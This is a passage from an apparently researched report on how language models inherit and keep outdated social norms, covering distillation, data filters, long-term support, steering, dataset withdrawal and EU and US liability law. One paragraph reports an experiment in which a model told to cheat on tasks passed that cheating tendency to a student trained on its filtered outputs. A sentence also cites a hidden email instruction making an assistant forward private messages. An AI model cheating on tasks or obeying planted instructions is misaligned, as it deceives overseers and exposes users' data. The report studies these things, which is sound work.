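This result is partly a consequence of the method, since undoing part of the last step should bring back some of what came before. But merging does something similar when it keeps only a fraction of each parent's changes. A merged model might therefore return to an older norm that one of its parents had dropped, though Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

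They also found that training exaggerates an imbalance in the examples. If 70% of the examples followed one party, the model sided with that party on more than 70% of the trained questions where it matched either side. The effect was weaker when the model reasoned before answering. This finding is about parties rather than older and newer norms, but the same could happen when a company adds a few new examples to an old fine-tuning set, and its model might then follow the older norm even more consistently than the examples do.

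### Preferences that pass through numbers

Distillation can transmit a preference even when the training examples seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues named this "subliminal learning" in 2025. In their experiments, as described by Nief and colleagues, they told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, then used the rest to train a student model that shared the teacher's base model. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes chose a cat.

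Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. In one test, a teacher model with a preference for wolves raised the share of its student's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. When the researchers removed the standard opening prompt that the student had seen in training, the share fell to 12.9%. The effect depended on the size of the adapter, disappeared with full fine-tuning, and didn't appear in Llama 3.1.

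A student may also pick up a preference close to its teacher's instead of the same one. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, again used teachers and students with the same base model. In 678 of 900 tests, some other preference grew more in the student than the one they had given the teacher. For instance, a teacher given a preference for emerald could increase its student's preference for green more than for emerald. If norms transfer in the same way, testing a student only for its teacher's exact prejudice could miss a related one.

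Liu and colleagues found that opinions can also transfer between model families. They made pairs of Llama teachers with opposite leanings on party, education or religion, had them answer ordinary test questions, and trained smaller student models on the answers. The students' opinions moved toward their teachers', even when the students were Qwen or OLMo models. One of the question sets includes moral disputes, which could reveal a teacher's opinions directly, but the effect also appeared with grade-school math problems.

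This is hard to reconcile with Nief and colleagues' results. Liu and colleagues compared students of opposite teachers, which may reveal a leaning too slight to change a student's favourite animal. They confirmed with full fine-tuning that training exaggerates imbalances. A similar check on distillation would help explain the disagreement.

Hidden signals may not matter much for passing on dated norms, because developers usually distil models from useful text, such as letters, summaries and advice, which expresses the teacher's norms openly. A student model can learn directly from such letters that a father should stay reachable during his parental leave.

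### Old answers, filters and word lists

Text generated by an old model can remain in use long after the model is retired. In March 2023, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a model they had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. OpenAI shut that model down in January 2024, but anyone can still train a new model on its answers.

If each generation of models learns partly from the one before, the lag can build up. Let *L*₀ be the lag in years of a model that learns nothing from older models, *c* the share of a norm that each later generation takes from its predecessor, and τ the number of years between generations. If the norm moves at a steady rate, the lag of the next generation at launch is

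*L*ₙ₊₁ = *c*(*L*ₙ + τ) + (1 − *c*)*L*₀

Suppose *L*₀ is 5 years and a new generation appears every 2 years. If half of the norm comes from the previous generation (*c* = 0.5), the lag levels off at 7 years. At 80% it levels off at 13 years, and it grows without limit only at 100%. These numbers are invented. Because developers select and correct the text they use, *c* may be close to zero for a dated norm that they notice, but it could be much higher for one they don't.

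An old model can also influence a new one by helping to filter its training data. Developers collect far more web text than they use and often rely on a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to pick the better pages. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes training such classifiers on Llama 2's judgments of web page quality. Llama 2 therefore helped select the text for Llama 3, although it doesn't appear in the line of descent above. Filtering for quality could also affect norms, since a classifier that mistook informal English for poor writing would remove the opinions of people who write that way.

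Fixed word lists are cruder. Google built C4, a large collection of web text, from pages gathered in April 2019 and dropped every page containing any word on a public list of obscene and offensive terms, whether the page was pornography or health advice. Dodge and colleagues estimated in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. Pages that mentioned lesbian or gay people were also especially likely to be removed.

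Meta included C4 in the training text for its first LLaMA model in 2023, so the list still affected a new model's training data four years later. The list would have removed harmless pages in any year, so not all of its effect is normative staleness. But it also stays the same when people begin to discuss a subject more openly. Fine-tuning won't make up for the missing pages unless somebody deliberately adds similar text.

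### Why developers may keep old norms on purpose

Developers also have reasons to train a new model to an old standard. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that set out how their models should behave, and both expect to revise these documents. But a major revision needs agreement among engineers, lawyers and managers, and it risks introducing new faults, while staff already know how to handle the current version's faults. Customers may have built software that relies on a model refusing certain requests. Users also get attached to a model's manner, as the protests over GPT-4o showed.

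How much these pressures will slow changes in norms is largely conjecture. Companies can overcome these pressures, as OpenAI did when it revised its rules on teenagers in August 2026.

Experimental evidence suggests that filtering an old model's text may not remove its tendencies. Researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat on tasks, kept only the outputs in which it hadn't cheated, and trained a model on them without the instruction. The trained model still tended to cheat, probably because those outputs contained reasoning about cheating. A developer who deletes all the openly sexist answers from an old model's text might likewise pass on some of the assumptions behind them, though the experiment didn't test this.

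Pressure to keep an old norm can also come from the public. If people expect assistants not to favour the government of the day, a company will find it harder to drop that rule unnoticed.

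## Long-term support and end of life in software, applied to models

Many software companies offer long-term support to customers who can't or won't upgrade, promising to maintain one version for a stated number of years without changing its features. The version then reaches its end of life and gets no more maintenance. Under a similar system for language models, people could know how long to rely on a model, and somebody might also be responsible for keeping its norms current.

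### How long-term support works

Canonical, the company behind the free operating system Ubuntu, releases a new version every six months. Most versions get nine months of updates, but every two years Canonical releases one with five years of free security fixes. Customers can extend this to ten years with a subscription and to 15 with a paid add-on, according to Ubuntu's published release dates. Version 14.04, which came out in April 2014, will get fixes until May 2029. Long-term versions make up 95% of installations, according to an estimate in Ubuntu's documentation.

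A long-term version keeps largely the same features it had at release. Suppose one includes release 3 of an image viewer, and somebody discovers that a specially made image can take over the computer. The viewer's developers fix the flaw in release 5, the newest. Canonical's engineers adapt the few lines of code that make up the fix to release 3 and send the result to customers. Programmers call this backporting. Customers get the fix without the other changes in releases 4 and 5, so the software they have built around release 3 should keep working.

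Microsoft ended normal support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025, about ten years after releasing it. Home users can get security fixes until 12 October 2027, according to Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)*. This coverage costs $30, or nothing if the user syncs their settings with Microsoft, and excludes new features, other fixes and technical support. Businesses pay $61 per device for the first year, $122 for the second and $244 for the third, according to ITPro's *New Windows 10 prices show Microsoft is getting desperate*. A business that joins late must also pay for the years it missed.

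Some organisations keep old software for the same reasons that others pin models. Canonical says upgrades can disrupt tightly controlled systems in regulated industries, and it has extended its maximum support from 10 years to 12 and then to 15. Longer support makes old software safer but keeps it in use longer. If a model received security fixes for 15 years but no other changes, its norms would have that long to go out of date.

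### Who keeps using software after its end of life

In October 2026, a year after normal support ended, Windows 10 still accounted for 25.2% of Windows desktop use worldwide, according to StatCounter figures in WinFuture's *Windows 11 legt unaufhaltsam zu* (2026). Windows 7, which lost free support in January 2020, accounted for 0.43%. StatCounter counts page views, according to Linuxiac's *Windows Drops Under 60% in Global Desktop OS Share*, so its figures leave out computers that never open a website, such as one that only runs a factory machine.

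*Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (Hale, 2026) gives a lower figure of 16.9% of Windows PCs in July 2026. The average Windows 10 device had about three times as many known vulnerabilities as the average Windows 11 device. TechSpot's *One in six Windows PCs still runs Windows 10* (2026) traces the warning to Lansweeper, whose software helps organisations track their equipment. Neither set of figures shows how many Windows 10 users were paying for extended fixes.

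A published end date and a newer version were enough to get most Windows 10 users to upgrade, but a large minority stayed on Windows 10. Some of them own computers that can't run Windows 11. People who run old open-weight models usually have no end date and get no warnings, so they have even less reason to switch to a newer one.

### What the support laws cover

Lawmakers have begun to regulate how long companies support their products. The table compares the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2023 ecodesign rules for smartphones and tablets, and the British rules under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022.

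| Rules | Apply from | Main duty on support | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027 | Handle security flaws, and state when support ends | 5 years, or the expected time in use if shorter |
| EU smartphone and tablet rules | 20 June 2025 | Give all devices of the same model, free of charge, the system updates the maker provides | 5 years after the maker stops putting the model on the market |
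| British product security rules | 29 April 2024 | State how long security updates will continue | None |

The Cyber Resilience Act is the broadest of these laws. It requires manufacturers to set a support period that reflects how long people can expect to use the product, so five years may be too short for a refrigerator. Manufacturers must tell buyers the month and year when support ends and, where technically feasible, notify users when that date arrives. A manufacturer that is closing down and can no longer comply must warn users beforehand. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report actively exploited flaws.

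None of these duties would normally cover a model's outdated norms. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that a "cyber threat" can exploit. A phone's manufacturer would therefore have to deal with a flaw that let a hidden instruction in an email make the assistant forward private messages. Congratulating "the bride and groom" on the wedding of two men involves no attacker, so it isn't a vulnerability. EU law defines cyber threats broadly enough to include circumstances that could harm users, but that definition would be hard to apply to a change in public opinion.

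The smartphone rules go a little further by covering updates that add functions as well as those that fix faults. If a phone maker includes a new language model in a system update, it can't charge for the update or withhold it from other phones of the same model with the same operating system. But the rules don't require the maker to produce a new language model. They apply "if" a maker provides updates, which arguably lets it provide none. The British rules would allow a support period of one month, as long as the maker stated it.

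These laws also leave out many of the deployments in which norms could fall furthest behind. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and most cars, which have their own rules. It also usually excludes software that runs only on a provider's servers, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of the European Commission's July 2026 guidance. But the Act would cover a toy maker's own server if the toy couldn't work without it.

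Open-weight models are harder to classify because the Act defines software as computer code, and weights are numbers that code uses. If a model counts as free and open-source software, a developer who gives it away and makes no money from it generally does not have the manufacturer's duties. A company that builds the model into a product it sells must still handle the model's security flaws. The Commission has left the Act's overlap with the AI Act for possible later guidance.

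One provision might bring in newer norms by accident. It lets a company stop fixing older versions of its software after releasing a substantially modified one, if users can move to the newest version for free and without other costs. An app with a built-in model could therefore lose security fixes unless its owner accepts the latest version, which may contain a newer model. Long-term support instead lets customers keep the old behaviour and still get the fixes.

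### Two systems that enforced old norms

Ordinary software can also outlast its designers' norms. When countries began to allow same-sex marriage, some databases had no way to record it. The programmer Sam Hughes argues in the essay *Gay marriage: the database engineering perspective* that how hard such a database is to fix depends on its original design.

Suppose a register office's database has a table of marriages with a "husband" column and a "wife" column, and rejects any entry in which the husband isn't male or the wife isn't female. A clerk can't enter the marriage of two women. To fix this, a programmer removes the check and renames the columns "spouse 1" and "spouse 2". The programmer must also stop the database from treating Anna and Beth as a different couple from Beth and Anna. Any other program that uses the table needs changes too, such as one that finds widows by looking in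 the "wife" column.

Hughes's hardest design to repair keeps men and women in separate tables, with each man's record pointing to his wife's. The programmer has to combine the tables, but a man and a woman may both have the number 512. One of them needs a new number, and every tax or address record that refers to that person has to be updated with it. The repair could take months, even if the law changed in a day. Hughes's examples are exercises in design, so they don't show how long any real office needed.

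Britain's pensions computer enforced a norm that officials had deliberately chosen. Women could claim a state pension at 60 and men at 65, so the government recorded everyone's sex. In *Hacking the Cis-tem* (2019), the historian Mar Hicks describes trans people who tried to correct the gender on their government-issued cards while the Ministry of Pensions was computerising its records. Hicks found explicit attempts to program trans people out of the system. The software applied the norms of its time and became outdated only as those norms changed.

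Decades later, the department still listed Christine Goodwin, a trans woman, as male. She had to keep paying national insurance contributions after 60, when other women stopped. The department marked her file "sensitive" to protect her privacy, so she needed a special appointment even for trivial matters. In 2002 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had violated her rights. Parliament then passed the Gender Recognition Act 2004, which lets trans people get legal recognition of their gender and a pension on that gender's terms.

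The new law did not remove the old information. In a case that reached the UK Supreme Court in 2017, a trans woman known as C objected that the pensions department's database still held her former gender. The department restricted access to such records, but staff could infer from the restriction that a customer was trans. The court accepted the department's reasons for keeping the information, which included calculating pensions and detecting fraud. Pension ages for men and women became equal in 2018, which removed one of the original reasons for treating the sexes differently.

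Changing the software alone would not have given Goodwin a woman's pension, because the law also classed her as a man. A company that updates its model's norms may face the same limit. If its leave policy still gives fathers two weeks, a model updated with newer norms about fatherhood can't grant them more, though it can write them a kinder letter.

### Why fixing a norm differs from fixing a flaw

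A security fix normally doesn't change a program's intended behaviour. After Canonical repairs an image viewer, ordinary pictures look the same as before, so a customer can install the fix with little testing. Updating a model's norms, however, means changing its answers to ordinary requests. If a staff assistant stops asking fathers to stay reachable during parental leave, some managers will notice and may object. A promise to keep a model's behaviour stable for five years therefore conflicts with a promise to keep its norms current.

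Vulnerabilities are also easier to confirm than changes in norms. A researcher can send the specially made image to a test computer and watch it take control of the machine. No such test exists for a change in what counts as a respectful way to address a customer. The difference is smallest where a norm comes from a law or a professional body. By October 2021, anyone could have pointed to the kidney task force's recommendation and shown that a model was still using the race multiplier. Security-style maintenance fits changes made by laws and professional bodies best, and changes in public opinion much less well.

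A norm may also change back, so the organisation that maintains a model would need a way to undo earlier updates to the model's norms. This differs from security maintenance, where nobody is likely to want a repaired flaw restored.

Outdated norms are also harder to locate in a language model than in the marriage database. A programmer can delete the line of database code that rejects two wives, but a model's assumptions about weddings come from calculations across billions of weights, which it also uses for everything else. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) reports changing a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. That single fact is a much narrower target than a model's assumptions about fathers, which can affect a letter, a work schedule or a job reference.

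The database's failure is at least obvious, because the clerk gets an error message and the couple complain. An old model gives a fluent answer, and the reader may never learn that a newer model would have answered differently.

### Partial fixes for a frozen model

The easiest fix is a new system prompt. Stating the year had little effect in Daryani and colleagues' tests, but a prompt can also state the norm itself, such as "do not ask staff on leave to remain reachable". This should work much better for the cases it describes, though the model's defaults will still apply elsewhere.

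An adapter can change a model's behavior in cases that nobody listed, because it changes how the model calculates its answers. Experiments by Christian and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues suggest that a norms adapter could work if it were trained on enough good examples, although neither group tried to update an old model. The adapter's makers should also test it on subjects the examples don't cover, where the model may still follow older norms.

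Another approach, called steering, alters a model's internal calculations while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Shin, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *TARDIS*, used it to help models cope with text from a different period. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, *h*. The researchers averaged these lists over text from the period the model was trained on, and again over text from the target period. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector:

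*v* = average *h* for the target period − average *h* for the training period

When the model processes a new text, the method replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength and direction of the change. The texts used to calculate *v* don't need labels, but the researchers chose α by testing eight values on examples with known answers.

The three tasks were to determine which of two conferences had published a paper, whether a Democrat or a Republican had written a tweet, and which of three news outlets had published an article. The largest improvement in accuracy was 19.2%, but average accuracy rose only from 83.8% to 85.9% for papers, from 69.4% to 71.7% for tweets, and from 78.5% to 79.0% for news articles.

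These gains don't show that steering can update norms. Shin and colleagues attribute the gains for papers and tweets mainly to changes in how common each answer was. If Democrats write a larger share of tweets in later years, a model can improve by guessing "Democrat" more often. For news articles, the best α was negative, so the method pushed the model's reading of newer text back toward the training period. This helped the model apply what it had learned from older articles, but it is the wrong direction for updating norms.

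The main model in these tests was a text classifier with only 60 million weights. Steering also requires access to a model's internal calculations, so it suits open-weight models better than those behind a provider's interface. Steering would be worth trying on a model that writes letters, using texts from two dates that discuss the same subject in different ways.

### What happened to withdrawn datasets

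Proposals to retire old models depend on people noticing a withdrawal and acting on it. Withdrawn datasets give some idea of how many would. In 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, which contained about 10 million photographs of some 100,000 people, and Duke University took down DukeMTMC, which contained surveillance video of people on its campus. Both had drawn criticism because the people in them hadn't agreed to the use of their images.

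Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship*, examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited these two datasets or an older one, Labeled Faces in the Wild. They found that researchers kept using the withdrawn datasets. People had already copied them, and some had made new datasets from parts of them, often under other names. Models trained on the photographs also stayed available. Unclear licences and explanations left it uncertain which uses were still allowed.

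Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022) found other datasets that kept circulating after they were withdrawn. In *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, they propose that a withdrawal notice should explain the risks, how to reduce the effect on users, how to appeal, the timetable, and what will happen to the data. They also propose that conferences and journals check whether new papers rely on withdrawn datasets, and that a central repository record what has happened to each dataset.

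Most of this would work for models too, and the appeal process would matter more. Someone who disagrees that a model's norms are outdated should be able to say so before others drop it. Publication checks would have to make exceptions, because researchers have good reasons to study old models. The checks would also miss most of the problem, since a company that screens job applications with an old model doesn't submit its work to a journal.

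The comparison with withdrawn datasets probably makes model withdrawal look a little too hard. Anyone who used MS-Celeb-1M after 2019 wanted those particular photographs, whereas many people with an old model would accept a newer one that did the same job on the same hardware. But people kept using the datasets even though their faults were well publicised and their owners had withdrawn them. People using a model that is merely old have much less reason to stop.

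### Review dates, notices and registries

A developer could add a review date to each model card, such as "check this model's norms before using it after June 2028". This would take almost no work and would help a careful buyer. A review date seems better than an expiry date, because a model doesn't become unsuitable for every use on one day. An old model may be fine for sorting invoices but unsuitable for advising on parental leave. However, few users would see the date, since a program loads a model without displaying its card.

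Software could read the date instead. npm, which installs components for JavaScript programs, shows a warning when a developer installs one that its publisher has marked as deprecated. The standards body OASIS has been working on OpenEoX, a common format for announcing when products lose support. Hugging Face already lets a model's developer name a newer version in a machine-readable field, which the site uses to display a link. Programs that load models could check the same field and show a warning.

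A developer could store a review date in the same file as the model's weights, and the program that runs the model could compare it with the computer's clock. This would work without an internet connection, so it would help a hospital that keeps its model on an isolated network. Once the date has passed, the program should warn people instead of refusing to run, since a sudden stop could do more harm than an outdated phrase. Only future models could include the date, because the developer can't add it to copies that people have already downloaded.

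A notice also has to identify the right model. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, examined 52,227 language models and found 148 ways of naming them. About 41% of the changes to weight files appeared in neither the names nor the documentation. A notice that version 1.1 is out of date could therefore miss a changed copy under the same name, or alarm people whose copy no longer has the problem.

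A public registry could identify models by a fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the model file and changes if any weight does. Each entry could give the training cutoff, the parent model, the end of support and any outdated norms that testers have found. Quantized or fine-tuned copies have different fingerprints, so the registry would depend on uploaders to name the parent. Ajibode and colleagues traced all 52,227 models to 299 base models. Testers could learn a good deal about the whole collection by examining those 299 first, although later training may have changed some of the norms.

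A registry would mainly help people who are already looking, such as a buyer comparing two products or a hospital checking its software each year. It would not count the copies in use or make anyone replace them, and it would need an organisation willing to maintain it longer than the models last.

### Long-term models with norm reviews

The most ambitious proposal is a long-term support version of a model whose maintainer reviews its norms on fixed dates. The maintainer would keep the weights, output format and main abilities stable for, say, five years. Once a year, it would ask the model a set of questions and compare the answers with new laws, professional guidance and surveys. A panel would decide which differences called for a change, and the maintainer would then publish the old and new answers and release an adapter or a revised prompt.

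Adapters suit this arrangement well because a long-term version would keep the same base model. Apple's adapters caused trouble for app developers because the company kept changing that model. The maintainer could also withdraw an adapter if a norm reversed or the panel had made a mistake.

The benefit of the reviews would depend on which norms the panel thought to examine. In the invented figures used earlier, a model starts 5 years behind a norm that moves 2 points a year, so after five years in service its gap is 20 points. Suppose a yearly review brings the same half of the model's norms fully up to date each time. Just before the fifth review, those norms are 2 points behind and the rest are 20 points behind. The average gap of 11 points is a large improvement, but a customer who saw five years of completed reviews might not suspect that half the norms had never been updated.

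Long-term support could also keep people on a model they would otherwise have replaced. If a company kept a reviewed model for five years instead of moving to a new one each year, its model would do better on the norms the panel examined but worse on the others, provided the newer models had more current norms. Long-term support makes most sense for customers who would keep an old model anyway, such as medical device makers or organisations with isolated networks.

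Maintainers should release updates to a model's norms separately from security fixes. If they combined the two, a customer who disliked a change in the model's manner might refuse both and leave a security flaw open. Separate updates let the customer test the model's new answers before accepting or declining the change. A contract could require the customer to record a reason for declining, so that keeping an old norm would at least be deliberate.

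If a developer abandons an open-weight model, someone else could do the reviews, since anyone can train an adapter for public weights. A hospital that copied the model to its own computers in 2023 would still have to hear about the adapter, test it and install it.

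## Legal duties to update, monitor or withdraw an ageing model

No law in the European Union or the United States appears to set a maximum age for a language model or to require regular updates to its norms. A company may still have to review an old model's norms under another law or a contract, and some laws can make an ageing model expensive to keep.

| Legal regime | Who owes a duty | How long it lasts | What triggers it | Whether it covers dated norms |
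|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The model's developer | The model's whole life | Putting the model on the EU market | Barely |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The maker of a product or component | Usually 10 years | An injury, damaged property or lost data | Only if they cause such damage |
| US employment discrimination law | The employer, and perhaps its software vendor | As long as the tool affects decisions | Unjustified exclusion of a protected group | Yes, if they affect such decisions |
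| US federal procurement rules | The vendor | The length of the contract | Contract terms on accuracy and neutrality | Only the norms the government has chosen |

### The AI Act's duties for model developers

Besides its rules for high-risk systems, the EU AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what they mean. The Commission normally considers a model general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and was trained using more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, about the amount needed to train a model with a billion weights. The old embedding models that lead Hugging Face's download lists don't generate language, images or video, so they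 normally fall outside these rules.

Under the Act, the "provider" is whoever develops such a model and puts it on the EU market, even for free. The provider must write technical documentation for regulators and keep it up to date for as long as the model is on the market or in use. It must also tell companies that build on the model what the model can and can't do, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

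This is a duty to update documents, and a provider can meet it without changing the weights. If a developer learns that its 2023 model still recommends the old kidney formula, it arguably has to tell the companies that build on the model, because they need to understand its limitations.

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, but not from those on copyright and training content. A model qualifies only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute it, and the developer doesn't charge for it. Many open-weight models don't qualify. For example, the Llama 3.1 licence requires companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model to ask for a separate licence, and the Commission lists limits of this kind as disqualifying. The exemption means that developers don't have to keep documentation current for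 some of the models most likely to stay in use without maintenance, though it may make sense for small developers.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must keep assessing and reducing such risks throughout the model's life. The risks include harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, so they could arguably include a model spreading discriminatory assumptions through thousands of products. But the Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and small, old models can express discriminatory assumptions too, for example in a condescending letter to a father about his parental leave.

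Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission says in its guidelines that they don't have to retrain these models, or make them unlearn anything, where this is impossible for actions already taken, where information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving it would be disproportionately difficult. They must disclose and justify such cases in their copyright policy and training summary. This passage is about training data and copyright, and nothing in the guidelines requires a developer to refresh a model because it is old.

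Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, require changes, have a model recalled from the market and impose fines. A recall could stop a developer from offering an open-weight model, but it wouldn't remove copies already downloaded.

### When a modified model gets a new provider

A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if it changes the model significantly. The European Commission's rule of thumb is that the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning will fall below this threshold.

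The computing power for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so a company that retrained all the model's weights would pass the threshold at about 5 trillion. Fine-tuning it on 10,000 letters of 500 tokens each takes 5 million tokens, a millionth of the amount needed to pass the threshold.

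Even a company above the threshold must document only its own changes and new training data. The AI Act therefore usually will not require anyone to describe the norms a derivative inherits from an older model.

### Injuries and insults under the Product Liability Directive

The AI Act regulates models before they cause harm, and product liability law determines who pays if they do. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law, so some details may differ between countries. The directive treats software as a product, even when it runs on a company's servers. An app first sold in 2027 is covered even if its model dates from 2023.

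A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The maker of a defective component can also be liable. Under the 1985 rules, a maker could usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. That defence would help the maker of a model whose advice was sound at release but became dangerous later. The new Directive removes the defence when the defect comes from something within the maker's control, including a missing software update needed to keep the product safe.

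A maker generally keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, so announcing the end of support may not end its responsibility. The maker isn't responsible if the owner fails to install an update. The right to compensation normally expires 10 years after the product went on the market, or 25 if an injury took a long time to appear. A substantial modification starts a new period. Without one, the owner of the 12-year-old device described earlier would normally have no claim for an injury after its tenth year.

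The Directive doesn't directly require updates. A product isn't defective merely because a better version exists, so an injured person can't win just by showing that a newer model would have given a more modern answer.

Suppose a company starts selling a health app in January 2027 with a model that learned mostly from text written before 2022. In 2028 the app tells a healthy man of 65 to take aspirin every day to prevent a first heart attack. Doctors once commonly gave this advice, but in 2022 an American expert panel recommended against starting daily aspirin at 60 or older because the risk of bleeding cancels out the benefit. The man follows the app's advice and has a serious stomach bleed. The bleed is a personal injury, the company could have updated the app, and people can reasonably expect a health app to follow major changes in medical advice.

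The company could reply that it supplied information, which the Directive doesn't count as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. An app that advises one person about their symptoms seems closer to a faulty device than to a newspaper column, so the man with the bleed should have a better case than the reader did. Courts haven't yet settled this for language models.

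An outdated insult would almost certainly not create liability under the Directive. Suppose the model in a messaging app describes a disabled woman with a word that was once a standard medical term and is now a slur. The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work. It doesn't list humiliation, and according to its introduction, discrimination alone doesn't trigger liability. The woman could claim only if the insult caused a recognised psychological injury, and she would still have to show that the app was unsafe, not just offensive.

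### Who pays when the model was free

The Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university gives away a model and a company builds it into a health app, the company, not the university, is liable for injuries caused by the model's defects. Whether a large company acts commercially when it gives away a model may depend on how it benefits. For instance, supplying software in return for personal data can count as commercial activity.

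A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can take on the maker's liability, as EUbusiness notes in its summary of the Directive. The test depends on how the change affects the product's purpose and risks, not on how much computing power it used. A company that fine-tunes an old general model to give medical advice could therefore be liable as a manufacturer even if it used far too little computing power to become a provider under the AI Act.

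### Why discrimination law reaches old models

Discrimination law applies to a decision about a person, whatever the age of the software behind it. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate on grounds including race, sex and religion. It covers both intentional discrimination and "disparate impact", where a neutral-looking practice disproportionately excludes one group without a good enough reason. EU law has a similar rule against indirect discrimination.

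Suppose an employer uses an old embedding model to rank applications for nursery jobs from 200 men and 200 women. It interviews 30 men (15%) and 50 women (25%), so the men's rate is 60% of the women's. US agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 80% as a warning sign, though not proof, of discrimination. If a rejected man sues and shows that the ranking caused the difference, the employer must show that the ranking is job-related and necessary for the business. The employer can't defend the ranking by saying that the software was normal when it was bought.

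Even if the employer can justify the ranking, the man can win under Title VII by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less discriminatory results, which could be a newer model. Title VII can therefore pressure an employer to replace an old model in a way the Product Liability Directive does not.

This pressure applies only to norms that affect protected groups in areas such as work, housing and credit. A model that marks down applicants who took several years off to raise children could expose an employer to a claim, because most of those applicants are women. A business whose model addresses every customer as "Sir" or "Madam" probably wouldn't face one in most places. To bring a claim, applicants also have to discover that software influenced the decision, and few will know which model an employer used.

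In the United States, an executive order of April 2025 declared a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts" and told federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority (Chang 2026, *Stanford Law Review Online*). The order can't repeal Title VII, so people can still sue. The law firm Fisher Phillips expected fewer federal cases and more private and state ones. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports that New York and New Jersey have moved the other way with their own rules. An employer operating nationwide may therefore face different current norms in different courts.

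### Mobley v. Workday

An employer that buys a hiring tool may not be the only company responsible for it. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software, and employers rejected him every time. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only sold the software and was not the employer.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of a federal court in California let the main claims in Mobley v. Workday continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. US discrimination laws cover an employer's agents, and Mobley alleged that employers had handed over part of their traditional work of screening and rejecting applicants. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, according to the legal research site Midpage. In May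 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim.

Workday then argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law doesn't give job applicants disparate-impact protection. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, HR Dive reports, but Judge Lin refused to dismiss the claim. In a later 2026 ruling, she allowed allegations that hiring tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave, but dismissed one plaintiff's race discrimination claim, according to the law firm Duane Morris in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. As of mid-2026, the court hadn't decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, so its rulings show only that a vendor may have to defend itself at trial.

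The agent theory depends on what the vendor does. A company that runs a screening service and recommends whom to reject does part of an employer's job. A developer that publishes general-purpose weights does none of this work, so the theory would be much harder to apply to Meta if an employer built its own hiring tool from Llama. The employer would still be responsible for its hiring decisions.

### What licences and contracts pass on

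Model developers mostly use licences and contracts to pass the risk of an outdated answer to their customers. Two open-weight licences and the standard business terms of two hosted services show how.

| Terms | Warranty | Limit on liability | What the user takes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 licence, used for many Qwen models | None | No liability unless the law requires it or the developer agrees in writing | Deciding whether the model is suitable |
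| Llama 3.1 licence | None, including for outputs | No liability for lost profits or indirect losses | Covering Meta's costs if others sue over the user's use of the model |
| OpenAI's business terms, 2025 | No promise that outputs are accurate | Generally the fees for the previous 12 months | Checking whether outputs are accurate and suitable |
| Anthropic's commercial terms, 2025 | No promise that outputs are accurate | Generally the fees for the previous 12 months | Checking outputs and warning users that they may be out of date |

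None of the four documents promises that a model's norms are current. Anthropic's terms come closest to mentioning staleness, but the warning they require is about recent events and information. OpenAI and Anthropic agree to defend business customers against certain copyright and other intellectual property claims, but not against discrimination claims.

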